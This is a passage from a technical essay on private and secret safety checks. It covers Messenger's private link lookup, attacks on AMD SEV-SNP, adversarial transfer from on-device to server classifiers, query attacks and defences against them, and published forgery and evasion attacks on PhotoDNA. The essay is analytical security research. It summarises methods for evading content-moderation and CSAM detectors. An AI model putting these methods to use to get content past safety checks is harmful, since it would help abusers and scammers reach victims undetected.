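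Grouping all entries for a domain in one bucket solves this, because the app then needs only one bucket per link. But it makes the buckets very uneven, because link-shortening services put huge numbers of links, good and bad, on a single domain. Suppose the list has 6.5 million entries of 32 bytes each, and an average bucket holds about 100 entries, or 3.2 KB. If one shortening service had 50,000 entries, its bucket would be 1.6 MB. The server pads every bucket to the size of the largest so that the length of a response reveals nothing, which means every user would have to download 1.6 MB for every link.

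Meta's solution is a "ruleset" that the app downloads in advance. Each rule pairs the first 8 bytes of a hash with a number of path segments to add. For the example link:

1. The app hashes example.com. In Meta's example the result begins with 08bd4dd11758b503, which the ruleset pairs with the number 2.
2. The app adds two segments and hashes example.com/a/b.
3. If the ruleset has no rule for the new hash, the app stops and uses its first two bytes as the bucket number. Otherwise it adds more segments and tries again.

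To build the ruleset, the server sorts all entries by domain. It then finds the largest bucket, adds a rule for the most common domain in it, and repeats this until every bucket is small enough.

The method fails if the list has redundant entries. If it contained both example.com and example.com/a/x, the rule above would send the app to the bucket for example.com/a/b, and the app would miss the entry for the whole domain, which would be in a different bucket. The server therefore has to drop the narrower entry, which the broader one already covers.

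The ruleset reveals a little about the list, because anyone can hash domain names and see which ones have a rule. A rule shows that Meta has listed many pages on that domain, which would be unsurprising for a link-shortening service.

### Finding a match inside the bucket

The app must now check whether any of the four forms is in the bucket. If the bucket contained ordinary hashes, anyone who received it could test millions of addresses against it offline. Meta instead stores each entry as the output of a pseudorandom function, which is like a hash that requires a secret key. The app and the server compute this function together using an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) protocol. The app gets the output for its address without learning the key, and the server learns neither the address nor the output.

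As an example with small numbers, suppose the server's key is 3, and the server and the app both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The server stores each entry as its hash raised to the power of 3. The app is checking the address example.com/a/b, which hashes to 4.

1. The app picks a random number, 5, and computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. It sends 12.
2. The server computes 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3. It returns 3.
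3. The app computes 3⁹ = 19,683, which leaves 18.

The server would have stored the same address as 18, because 4³ is 64, which also leaves a remainder of 18. If the bucket contains 18, the address is on the list. Raising to the power of 9 undoes the app's random power of 5 because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps here, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11. The server received only 12, which any other address could also have produced with a different random number. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can work out the key from the answers.

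The app sends one such "blinded" value for each form of the address and adds dummy values to reach a fixed total, which hides how many segments the address has. The app makes the final comparison itself, so the server doesn't learn whether the link was on the list. Thinkst's *Advanced Browsing Protection for Facebook Messenger* (2026), a summary of a conference talk on the system, makes the same claim.

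### Hiding the bucket number

The server has to read the bucket number to return the right bucket. To limit who else can see it, the app encrypts the number for a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. Meta uses AMD's version of this technology, SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the software running the physical computer never gets the encryption key. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a report identifying the code the virtual machine started with. The app checks this report before it sends anything. The report also needs a signature from the witness of a public log, which is meant to prevent Meta from showing different code to different users.

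Encryption doesn't hide which parts of memory the machine reads, so someone with administrator rights on the physical computer could watch the reads and infer the bucket number. The simplest remedy is to read every bucket for each request. Meta keeps several copies of the database in memory so that several requests can run at once.

Meta also uses a faster method called Path ORAM (oblivious RAM, or memory whose access pattern reveals nothing). It stores the buckets in a tree and assigns each one to a random path from the root to a leaf. To fetch a bucket, the machine reads the whole path, assigns the bucket to a new random path, and writes everything back. An observer sees a random path each time, even when two requests are for the same bucket. A tree for 65,536 buckets has about 17 levels. With four buckets at each position, a common choice, the machine reads about 68 buckets instead of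 65,536.

Finally, Messenger sends requests through a relay run by another company, using OHTTP as Chrome does, so Meta doesn't see the user's IP address. Meta's post doesn't name the company. For a related WhatsApp system, NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025) names Fastly, which also runs Chrome's relay.

| Layer | What it hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded values | The address | Meta's servers |
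| OPRF key | The entries in the bucket | The user |
| Confidential virtual machine | The bucket number | Other software and staff at Meta |
| Path ORAM | Which bucket the machine reads | Anyone watching its memory |
| Padding | The number of path segments and the size of the bucket | Anyone measuring the messages |
| OHTTP relay | The user's IP address | Meta |

### What a break in the hardware would expose

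Researchers have broken SEV-SNP repeatedly since 2025, with and without physical access to the machine.

In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that records traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which include a newer defence that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Asad and colleagues point out that the design trusts whoever has physical possession of the machine. Here that is presumably Meta, so the hardware may protect users from an intruder or a rogue administrator but can't protect them from Meta.

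Software attacks matter more, because SEV-SNP is supposed to stop them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the host's software and startup firmware but never touches the hardware. By misdirecting data inside the chip during startup, the attacker can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes a second attack through the chip's internal connections, and *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a different software attack that lets the host tamper with a confidential virtual machine.

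AMD has responded to such attacks with updates, and the attestation report shows which version a server runs, so an app can refuse an outdated one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they extracted the secret the chip uses to derive its signing keys, and could then forge a report for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depended on a vulnerability that was already public. That does little to help people who rely on a Milan server's reports, since the versioned keys were meant to keep old vulnerabilities from undermining new versions. Meta hasn't said in its post which generation it uses.

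For Messenger, however, even a complete break of the hardware would expose little. An attacker who read the bucket numbers would learn 16 bits about each link. With the 271 million domains registered in 2013, that leaves about 4,100 domains per bucket, although a very popular site in the bucket would be a good guess. The attacker wouldn't learn the link's address, because the blinding doesn't depend on the hardware, or the user's IP address, because the relay has removed it. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses AI to summarise messages, depends far more on the same kind of hardware because its servers have to read the messages.

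An intruder who stole the OPRF key could do more damage to the list. Until Meta changed the key, he could test addresses offline against any buckets he had saved.

### Code that outsiders could not inspect

Asad and colleagues note that an attestation report identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is safe, so somebody has to examine the code itself. When Meta described the system in March 2026, it had not yet released the files that outside researchers would need for this, but said it aimed to host them "in the near future". It had published its Path ORAM library as open source, but that is only one component.

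Without the files, the public log can show that everyone gets the same code, but users still have to trust Meta about what the code does.

Audits of the WhatsApp system suggest what such a review might find, since Meta says the hardware setup is similar. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One of the eight was that attestation had no freshness guarantee, which can generally let an attacker reuse an old report. Attestation was also not tied to Meta's machines, so a key stolen from an AMD processor elsewhere might have been enough to impersonate the server. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how the notable problems were fixed. Neither document covers Messenger, and some of the problems may never have existed there.

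Trail of Bits also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the WhatsApp virtual machine's image, which made independent review harder. Publishing the image would only partly solve this, because researchers could examine the finished program but couldn't confirm that it came from the published source code. NCC Group went further, saying that full transparency would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation.

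### Does hiding the list hinder attackers?

Meta says it does not send the whole list to the phone because the list is too large, changes too often, and could help attackers get around the system.

The need for frequent updates is a better reason than size to keep the list on the server. A new entry there protects people as soon as Meta rebuilds the buckets, whereas a new entry in Apple's filter takes effect only after the phone's next download. Size alone is a weak reason because a Bloom filter like the ones in Apple's system would hold the 6.5 million entries in the earlier example in about 14 MB, compared with 208 MB for full hashes.

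The third reason is only partly right. A phisher mostly wants to know whether Meta has found his own site, and he can check by turning on the setting, sending himself the link in an encrypted chat and tapping it. If he gets a warning that doesn't appear in the default setting, the address is on the list and he can move to a new domain. He can check 100 domains with 100 taps or a short script. Hiding the list doesn't prevent this, and Meta, like the operator of an Apple filter, can't see which address he is checking.

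Secrecy makes the list harder to copy. Every test in Meta's design needs a calculation by the server, unlike a test against Apple's filter. In the example, a returned bucket contains about 100 random-looking values, and the app can't tell which addresses they stand for without the server's help.

Someone with a modified app could test more addresses with each request. The server can't tell dummy values from real ones, so they could replace the dummies with other addresses. If Meta uses one key for all buckets, they could also save the buckets and compare the results with them later. Meta hasn't published the fixed number of values per request. If it were ten, testing 271 million domains would take about 27 million requests. Meta could notice that much traffic, but the relay that protects its users would also make it harder to trace the requests to one person.

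## Attacks on a server check the attacker cannot see

Messenger's server holds a list, so an attacker can find out whether his address is on it by tapping the link. A server that runs a model is harder to probe, because it classifies every possible input and nobody outside the operator can see the boundary between harmless and harmful. Someone who has extracted the local check can still learn about that boundary, either by finding mistakes in the local model and hoping the server's model shares them, or by sending inputs to the server and looking for signs of its verdict.

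### Why models share mistakes

Researchers use "surrogate" for the model an attacker holds and "target" for the model he wants to fool. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a pure transfer attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends the target no queries while he prepares his input.

A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the local check scores a page as 3a + 4b and the server scores it as 4a + 3b, where a and b measure two properties of the page. The attacker can change the page only slightly, so the squares of his changes to a and b can add up to at most 1. To lower the local score as far as possible, he lowers a by 0.6 and b by 0.8, which reduces it by 5. The same changes reduce the server's score by 4.8, although he knows nothing about its formula. If the server's formula were 4a − 3b, they would leave its score unchanged.

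Transfer therefore depends on how similarly the two models respond to a change in the input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove that in the limiting case, where two networks give the same output for every input, any change to an input has exactly the same effect on both, even if the networks work quite differently inside. They argue that real networks come close to this because similar training data and objectives produce similar outputs.

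They tested the idea on ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting point. They searched for one pattern of pixel changes that made some of the networks assign 20 pictures to a chosen wrong category. The pattern worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. The changes were fairly large, though, which may make the result look better than it should. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a large change can simply spoil a picture for every model. They prefer to limit the change in each pixel to 4/255 of the brightness range, where many studies allow 16/255.

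### When the local model comes from the server's

An operator with a large model on its servers can make a smaller one for phones by quantising it (storing each weight in, say, 8 bits instead of 32), pruning it (setting unimportant weights to zero), or distilling it (training a small model to reproduce its outputs). With all three methods, the local model responds to inputs much as the server's model does, so it is a useful surrogate for an attacker.

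*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) found that inputs built to fool a model still transferred between its full and compressed versions, only marginally less so after heavy pruning. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports much the same for pruned image networks. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) reports that such inputs also transfer from one compressed version to another, though how well depends on the model, the compression method and the attack. *TT-SEAL* (2026) points out that even a partial leak of the server's parameters can help an attacker build a closer substitute. Distillation also seems to produce good surrogates. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), inputs built with a small model that had learned from several large ones transferred well to a hidden target.

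*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020), however, found only limited transfer between pruned and full models for universal attacks, which apply one pattern of changes to many images. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression* (2022) describes a pruning method that shifts the model's decision boundaries so that inputs built on the full model mostly fail on the pruned one. But an attacker with the local weights works in the other direction, from the small model to the large one, so that result is only weak evidence that an operator could use compression to prevent these attacks.

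Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed measurements in *A Tale of Two Models*. They quantised three image classifiers to 8 bits. The quantised versions kept at least 96% of the originals' accuracy, but on 6–8% of pictures one version was right and the other wrong. They then took 3,000 pictures that all the models classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8/255, which people generally don't notice.

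An ordinary attack on the compressed model fooled it on more than 98% of the pictures. On 30–51% of the pictures, depending on the design, the compressed model was wrong and the original model was right. The original was therefore also wrong on roughly half to two thirds of the pictures, although the attack had not used it.

Hao and colleagues wanted the opposite, a picture that fools the compressed model and leaves the original unaffected. Their attack searches for the small change $\delta$ that maximises

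$$p_{\text{orig}}(x+\delta) - c\,p_{\text{comp}}(x+\delta),$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the correct label and $c$, normally 1, sets the balance between the two goals. In one example, the compressed model took a pineapple for a pile of stones with 79% confidence, while the original still recognised a pineapple with 76% confidence.

| What the attacker holds | Attack | Pictures that fool only the compressed model |
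|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | Ordinary | 30–51% |
| Both models | Differential | 92–97% |
| Compressed model | Differential, with a rebuilt original | 71–96% |
| Neither | Differential, with both rebuilt | 30–77% |

The third row matters most here because it describes someone who has extracted a local check. Hao and colleagues rebuilt an approximation of the large model by training a full-precision network to imitate the compressed one, and the original usually behaved as the approximation predicted. The figure may overstate how much an attacker can learn from the compressed model alone, because the originals started from public pretrained weights and the rebuilt models started from the same ones where possible. An attacker would not have that advantage if the operator had trained its server model from scratch.

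### What the difference is worth to an attacker

An attacker who wants to evade a flags-only system needs only a miss by the local check, so the differential attack is unnecessary. It is even slightly harmful to him, because if the operator runs its server model on a sample of unflagged items, an item that fools only the local check will stand out, while one that fools both won't. Hao and colleagues considered their attack hard to detect because the companies they had in mind validate and debug with the original model alone, which gives the right answer. An operator that compares both models' answers can see that they disagree. Where the server checks everything, evasion requires an input that fools both models, and the relevant figure is the ordinary attack's half to two thirds.

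Forging a verdict against someone else also requires both models to be wrong. The share from the ordinary attack is again a rough guide, though the tests used a thousand categories of everyday objects rather than a choice between harmful and harmless.

The differential attack is best suited to flooding the server, because it can produce items that the local check flags and the server rejects. These items use up the operator's computing time but never reach its reviewers, so an attacker who wants to wear out the reviewers still needs inputs that fool both checks.

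If an operator makes its phone model by compressing its server model, an attacker who rebuilds the phone model has a fair approximation of the server model. The attacker can use it to choose the few queries worth sending to the server.

### Small models against unrelated large ones

The obvious remedy is to train the two models separately. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a small image classifier for devices with a much larger one in the cloud. The device sends a picture to the cloud when the small model's confidence is low, rather than when a local check flags the picture. Altering pictures to lower that confidence raised the share sent from 46.3% to 99.9%. An independently trained cloud model then classified 82.4% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 90.6% of the originals. That loss is much smaller than in Hao's compressed pairs, but the alterations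 were designed only to lower the small model's confidence. Alterations designed to cause wrong answers would probably do more damage.

An attack can overload the server even if the answers stay right. In an example from Gu and colleagues, 50 requests arrive each second, and the device normally sends 23 of them to the cloud. The cloud can process about 36.5, a limit it reaches once about half of the 50 requests contain altered pictures. Their attack could at most roughly double the cloud's work per request, because the device already sent 46% of pictures. A local check that flags 1% of content, as in the worked example at the start, leaves room for a hundredfold increase. An attacker can already send what he likes from his own device, so this mainly matters if he gets crafted content in front of many other people. Gu and colleagues propose capping the number of requests sent to the cloud and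 using the local answer for the rest. In a safety system, that would mean either acting on unconfirmed flags or ignoring them.

Making an unrelated model give one particular wrong answer is hard. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a basic attack built on one kind of image network succeeded in an average of 2.5–2.9% of attempts against networks of a different kind, and the paper's improved version succeeded in 7.5–9.4%. The improved version also fooled Google's commercial image service in a few published examples. In one, the service wrongly identified an American lobster with 89% confidence. A check that only outputs "harmful" or "harmless" is probably easier to steer than these figures suggest, because any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

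An attacker can also combine the extracted model with public ones. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that success against unseen image classifiers grows steadily with the number of surrogate models. Gupta and colleagues saw no such gain with up to seven surrogates, but theirs all had the same design, so the variety of models may matter more than their number.

Defending models against attacks can make them similar in a new way. Wang and colleagues tested defences that clean an image before a classifier sees it. An attack built on one public cleaning method worked on average 80.4% of the time against other methods, even at the stricter limit of 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier after cleaning, so the test covered only secrecy about the cleaning method, which gave little protection. The researchers do not expect the same result for detectors that reject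 suspicious inputs.

Papers disagree on whether a hardened local model also makes a better surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened classifiers and concluded that their robustness did not predict transfer. But the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so there could still be a moderate effect in either direction. *Defense That Attacks* claims the opposite in its subtitle, "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers".

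### Attacks that need only a yes or a no

If the attacker can get verdicts from the server, he doesn't have to rely on resemblance. In a decision-based attack, he learns only whether the server accepts or catches an input. He starts with one input that the server accepts and a harmful one that it catches. The verdict changes somewhere between the two, and the attack searches for accepted versions of the harmful input that are closer and closer to the original.

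If the server check is a model, an attacker can easily find one input that gets "yes" and one that gets "no" to start from. But an attacker who has no item on a secret list of hashes gets "no" to everything, and so has no boundary between the two answers to follow.

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured how many queries the best-known attacks on an image classifier need. The earliest attack originally took more than 100,000. The table gives the median number of queries that better-tuned versions of the attacks needed to fool the classifier with a small change to the image, and how many of those queries the classifier flagged.

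| Attack | Limit on | Total queries | Caught queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Overall change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Change per pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Change per pixel | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Researchers had mostly tried to reduce the total. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because a service hardly notices a harmless upload but may suspend an account over a harmful one. They write the cost as

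$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{caught}}\,c_{\text{caught}},$$

and estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a caught query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

Attacks can reduce the number of queries the server catches by making more queries that it accepts. The paper takes its title from a similar puzzle, in which one must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. Suppose the boundary between an accepted picture and a caught one lies at one of 10,000 steps. Halving the interval each time takes about 14 queries, of which the server catches about 7. Moving one step at a time from the accepted side takes up to 10,000 queries, but the server catches only the last. Searching first in steps of 100 and then in single steps takes up to 200 queries, and the server catches two.

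With this idea, their version of RayS needed only 103–181 caught queries depending on the task, 2.1–2.4 times fewer. The tradeoff is worse for attacks that limit the overall change. Their version of HopSkipJump reduced caught queries by a factor of about 1.6 on the classifier in the table but multiplied accepted ones by about 1,400. By those figures, their version helps the attacker only if a caught query is more than about 3,300 times as bad as an accepted one.

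They also attacked a commercial detector of nude and sexual images, using 200 pictures from a public collection that another classifier had confidently labelled as such material. The changes needed were larger here and visible to people. The original RayS took 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172, while the modified one took 311, of which it flagged 79. Meta's rules at the time imposed a one-day ban on posting after seven violations, so the modified attack would use up 12 accounts and the original 25. If the attacker waited out each one-day ban and continued to the tenth violation, which brings a 30-day ban, the modified attack would need about 8 accounts. The detector itself was a paid service designed to receive such pictures, and it does not penalize users for submitting them, so the experiment measured queries but did not test how a platform would react.

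An attacker who already has a compressed copy of the server's model would probably need fewer queries than any of these attacks, because he can start from an input that has a good chance of working. He can look for that input on the copy without sending the server any queries it could catch.

### Detecting the search

A search of this kind sends the server hundreds of nearly identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for clusters of similar ones. It also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks that disguise their queries to evade this detection.

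The first design kept a separate history for each account and banned the account after a match. *Blacklight* (2020) objects that this design reset after every detection and caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight instead compares short hashes of the inputs across all users and refuses the matching query without banning anyone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences like Blacklight reduced the success of the best query attacks to as little as 0%, and that one defence against copying a model through its answers forced the attacker to open up to 65 accounts.

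Those results come mostly from attacks that ignored the defence. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) states its conclusion in its title. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an attacker can adjust the size and direction of each step so that no two queries are similar enough to match. In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) found that query attacks got past three earlier defences more than 60% of the time in most cases on one dataset. They got past MalProtect's own defence, which uses more than one kind of evidence, at most about 18% of the time. An operator can lower the similarity threshold to catch queries that are less alike, but ordinary users also send similar queries, such as burst photos, which would look much like the middle of an attack.

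Defences that rely on query histories can work only where the server receives readable content, such as the reports from Chrome's phishing and scam detectors. Private lookups, such as those in Chrome, Apple's URL filter and Messenger, don't give the server a readable history.

### Showing or hiding the verdict

Every query attack requires the attacker to get answers from the system. With Chrome, he can put a page on his own domain, open it in the browser and see whether the red warning appears. Each attempt shows Google the page, and he may lose the domain as a result. But Chrome can't hide the answer from him, because it has to warn victims before they type a password, and he can use the same browser they do.

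Apple's 2021 photo-scanning design could use cryptography to hide match results from the phone because the system acted against the phone's owner rather than protecting them. To learn even once whether an altered picture still matched, an attacker would have had to use about 30 illegal pictures, lose an account and be reported to the authorities. No experiment on query attacks makes a single answer nearly that hard to get.

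Operators that hide the verdict still have to act on it sooner or later, and their actions leave signs:

- An attacker who uploads one variant from each of 50 accounts can learn which variants the server caught from which accounts disappear. He has to allow for accounts that the operator blocks for other reasons.
- An appeal can confirm what the check found, if the operator explains its decision. If the operator restores the account, the attacker learns that a reviewer disagreed with the server's model, and perhaps which kind of picture divides them.
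- Response times can show where an item went. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the device answered in 1.3 milliseconds and the cloud model took 27.4, and an attacker who could observe only this difference would need at most 31 observations per picture. They did not test it over a real network, where delays vary. Someone with the local weights knows anyway which items go to the server, but a reply that takes a day instead of a second would still suggest that a person looked.
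- A website's owner can see when his site appears on a public blocklist or drops out of search results. If he then changes the site and asks for a review, its removal from the blocklist tells him that the change was enough.

Random answers obscure these signs less than one might expect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that an attacker who keeps repeating an attack soon succeeds if the defence stops it only some of the time.

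### Acting late and in batches

An operator can also wait days or weeks after the server's verdict before blocking the account (delayed enforcement), or collect verdicts and act on all of them on one day (batched enforcement). If an account has uploaded 20 variants before it is blocked, the attacker learns only that the server caught at least one of them.

Slow answers hurt query attacks because each query depends on earlier answers. At one answer per second, RayS's 328 queries take about five and a half minutes. Sent one after another at one answer per week, they take more than six years. An attacker with many accounts can send some queries at the same time. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries to try out directions, and many of those can run in parallel. The other 7%, about 120 queries, would still take more than two years unless the attacker used more accounts to run those in parallel too.

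Delaying the response does not help with warnings, because most malicious sites are gone within minutes. It also leaves harmful posts online unless the operator immediately hides them from everyone but the uploader, which the attacker can check for by using a second account.

Much of the harm from this secrecy falls on people whom the check wrongly accuses. Suppose the server flags five of a photographer's harmless pictures as prohibited each week. If she hears about the first one immediately, she can appeal or stop posting that kind of picture. If the operator acts only once a month, she has about 20 violations before she hears anything, twice the number that led to a 30-day ban under Meta's rules. By then she may no longer know which pictures were flagged, and the operator has a reason not to tell her, because a precise explanation would help an attacker just as much.

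Batching also delays the operator's discovery of its mistakes. A service with 10 million uploads a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 10,000 of them daily. If a faulty update caused those errors, appeals would reveal it within a day or two under immediate enforcement. Under monthly enforcement, 300,000 errors could accumulate first, and at five minutes per appeal, reviewers would need 25,000 hours to correct them. An operator could use the delay to recheck its verdicts before acting and spare many of those users, but users can't see whether it does.

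### When the server has nothing to judge

These precautions don't stop an attacker who just wants to get past a system that sends the server only flagged items, because his attack doesn't have to work on the server's model and he doesn't have to query it. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the ordinary attack fooled the compressed model more than 98% of the time, so if that model were the local check, the server would receive fewer than two in every hundred altered items. When the team compressed a public model whose makers had trained it on attacks to make it more robust, the compressed version still classified about 23% of altered pictures correctly.

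Such an attack works because every device runs the same model. Zhang and colleagues propose giving each user a variant with different weights and structure that performs about as well on ordinary inputs. In their tests on image classifiers, this reduced the success of attacks built on one device and used on another by 49% on average. The researchers rearrange the network's layers as well as changing its weights because anyone with several devices could compare their variants.

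Halving the success rate could matter more for a phishing page than for a single photo, because many people open the same page and a flag from any one device sends it to the server. If each victim's device had an independent 50% chance of flagging the page, the chance that the first ten all missed it would be about 1 in 1,000. The real chance is higher because variants of one original model are not independent, and the experiments don't show how many altered inputs fool every variant.

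## PhotoDNA and the argument over secret checks

Operators usually protect a server check by keeping it secret. One example is PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that many large online services use to recognise known CSAM. It normally runs on their servers, where users can't inspect it, and for more than a decade companies could get the code only by signing a confidentiality agreement. Then somebody published a working copy, and researchers began to attack it.

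### How the workings became public

Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 and later donated the rights to NCMEC, which licenses it under non-disclosure agreements. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) write in *Squint Hard Enough* that neither Microsoft nor NCMEC explains the secrecy, and assume that both fear public analysis would make detection less effective.

PhotoDNA's secret method became public in stages. Hany Farid, one of its inventors, had published an outline. Neal Krawetz, a photo forensics expert who regularly reports CSAM to NCMEC, worked out the rest himself. OSnews' *One bad apple* explains that he had to because NCMEC refused to countersign the confidentiality agreement. In 2020 somebody extracted a compiled copy from forensic software, and by 2021 it was on the code-sharing site GitHub.

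According to Krawetz's description, which Prokos and colleagues summarise, PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It divides the result into 36 overlapping squares and measures how strongly the brightness in each square changes to the left, right, up and down, giving 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Two pictures match if their numbers are close enough, for instance if the 144 differences add up to less than a threshold.

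Microsoft has not published the threshold that services use. To choose one, Prokos and colleagues compared 157 different pictures with each other. The closest pair had a distance of 1,809, so they chose 1,800, an average difference of 12.5 per number. At this strict threshold, PhotoDNA recognised only 71% of lightly cropped copies and 34–43% of recompressed ones. A service with a looser threshold would miss fewer copies but be easier to fool with a forged match.

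### Forging and evading with the leaked copy

Prokos and colleagues first tried to forge matches. Their program starts with an ordinary picture and the hash of an unrelated one. It adds many faint patterns of random noise to the picture and records how much closer each pattern brings the hash to the target. It then changes the picture slightly, based on the patterns that helped, and repeats the process up to 20,000 times. The program needs only to compute hashes, so the attacker doesn't have to understand PhotoDNA.

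They tested 30 random pairs of pictures. The paper's main text reports 17 successes, but its comparison of several versions of the attack reports 25 to 27, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Each attempt took about four hours on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card.

The same program forged matches for all 30 pairs under PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published in full in 2019, but it changed the pictures nearly twice as much as it had for PhotoDNA. Prokos and colleagues consider PDQ somewhat more resistant to forgery than PhotoDNA. This small comparison gives no evidence that ten years of secrecy had made PhotoDNA the stronger design.

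To evade detection, they altered a picture of a boat until its hash was 4,000 away from the original's, more than twice the threshold, and the boat was still easy to recognise. The search took less than an hour and used only yes-or-no answers about whether the two pictures matched. The paper gives only this one example and no success rate, so it proves that evasion is possible but not that it works reliably.

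One of their experiments supports secrecy. They trained a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA's outputs and used the imitation to forge pictures, but none of the 30 forgeries fooled the real function. This suggests that an attacker without the actual function would have found forgery much harder. The evidence is weak, because the imitation was poor and a better one might have produced more effective forgeries.

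By March 2026, attackers needed far less time. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function that gives the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large collection of test images. They found that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A dark red pixel (90, 0, 0) and a dark blue one (0, 0, 90) therefore count as the same, and an attacker can recolour a picture without changing its hash as long as each pixel's sum stays the same. They also found that the function consists of simple linear pieces, so a program can calculate which changes to make instead of guessing with noise.

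With this description, their attacks forged matches and evaded detection with success rates at or near 100%, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. They could also produce two different pictures with exactly the same hash, which the earlier attack usually couldn't do without running much longer. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version in use but withheld the details.

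I think Deryck and colleagues go too far in concluding that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal content, at least for the services that run it today. On those services, a forged match reaches a person who can look at the full picture, and many offenders presumably never alter their files. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* calls it an important tool against CSAM, although that study tests only normal use, not attacks. But anyone can now evade PhotoDNA by running a program for a few minutes, and no reviewer sees the pictures it misses.

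### One in 50 billion

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking how often PhotoDNA makes mistakes when no one is trying to fool it. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) traces the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. The same number appears among the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, so it may have been a design goal that was later reported as a test result.

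Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the leaked code on about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces and compared every photo with every other. They measured distance differently from Prokos and colleagues and used two thresholds that earlier research had recommended.

| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different pictures that matched | 1 | 32 |
| Copies of the same picture that failed to match | 24.1% | 17.8% |

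Earlier research had claimed that such thresholds gave no false positives and missed less than 1% of copies. The 2008 requirements also included recall of at least 99%.

Whether the false positives contradict "1 in 50 billion" depends on whether that figure refers to comparisons or pictures. The test compared about 20 billion pairs and produced one error at the stricter threshold, a rate of about 1 in 20 billion comparisons. With only one error, that is compatible with Farid's figure. But the 2008 requirement applies to pictures, and a service compares each uploaded picture with its whole list. If the list had a million entries, 1 upload in 20,000 would match wrongly at the stricter threshold and 1 in 600 at the looser one. Ordinary photos are less alike than celebrity portraits, so the real rates are probably lower, but they would have to be millions of times lower to meet the requirement.

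The researchers asked organisations with access to CSAM to help them test the functions on real material but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. They say their results are accurate for the version of PhotoDNA now in use. They also contacted Apple, which reproduced all their results for NeuralHash.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard objection to secret checks comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued that a military cipher must not depend on keeping its design secret, because the enemy may capture it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

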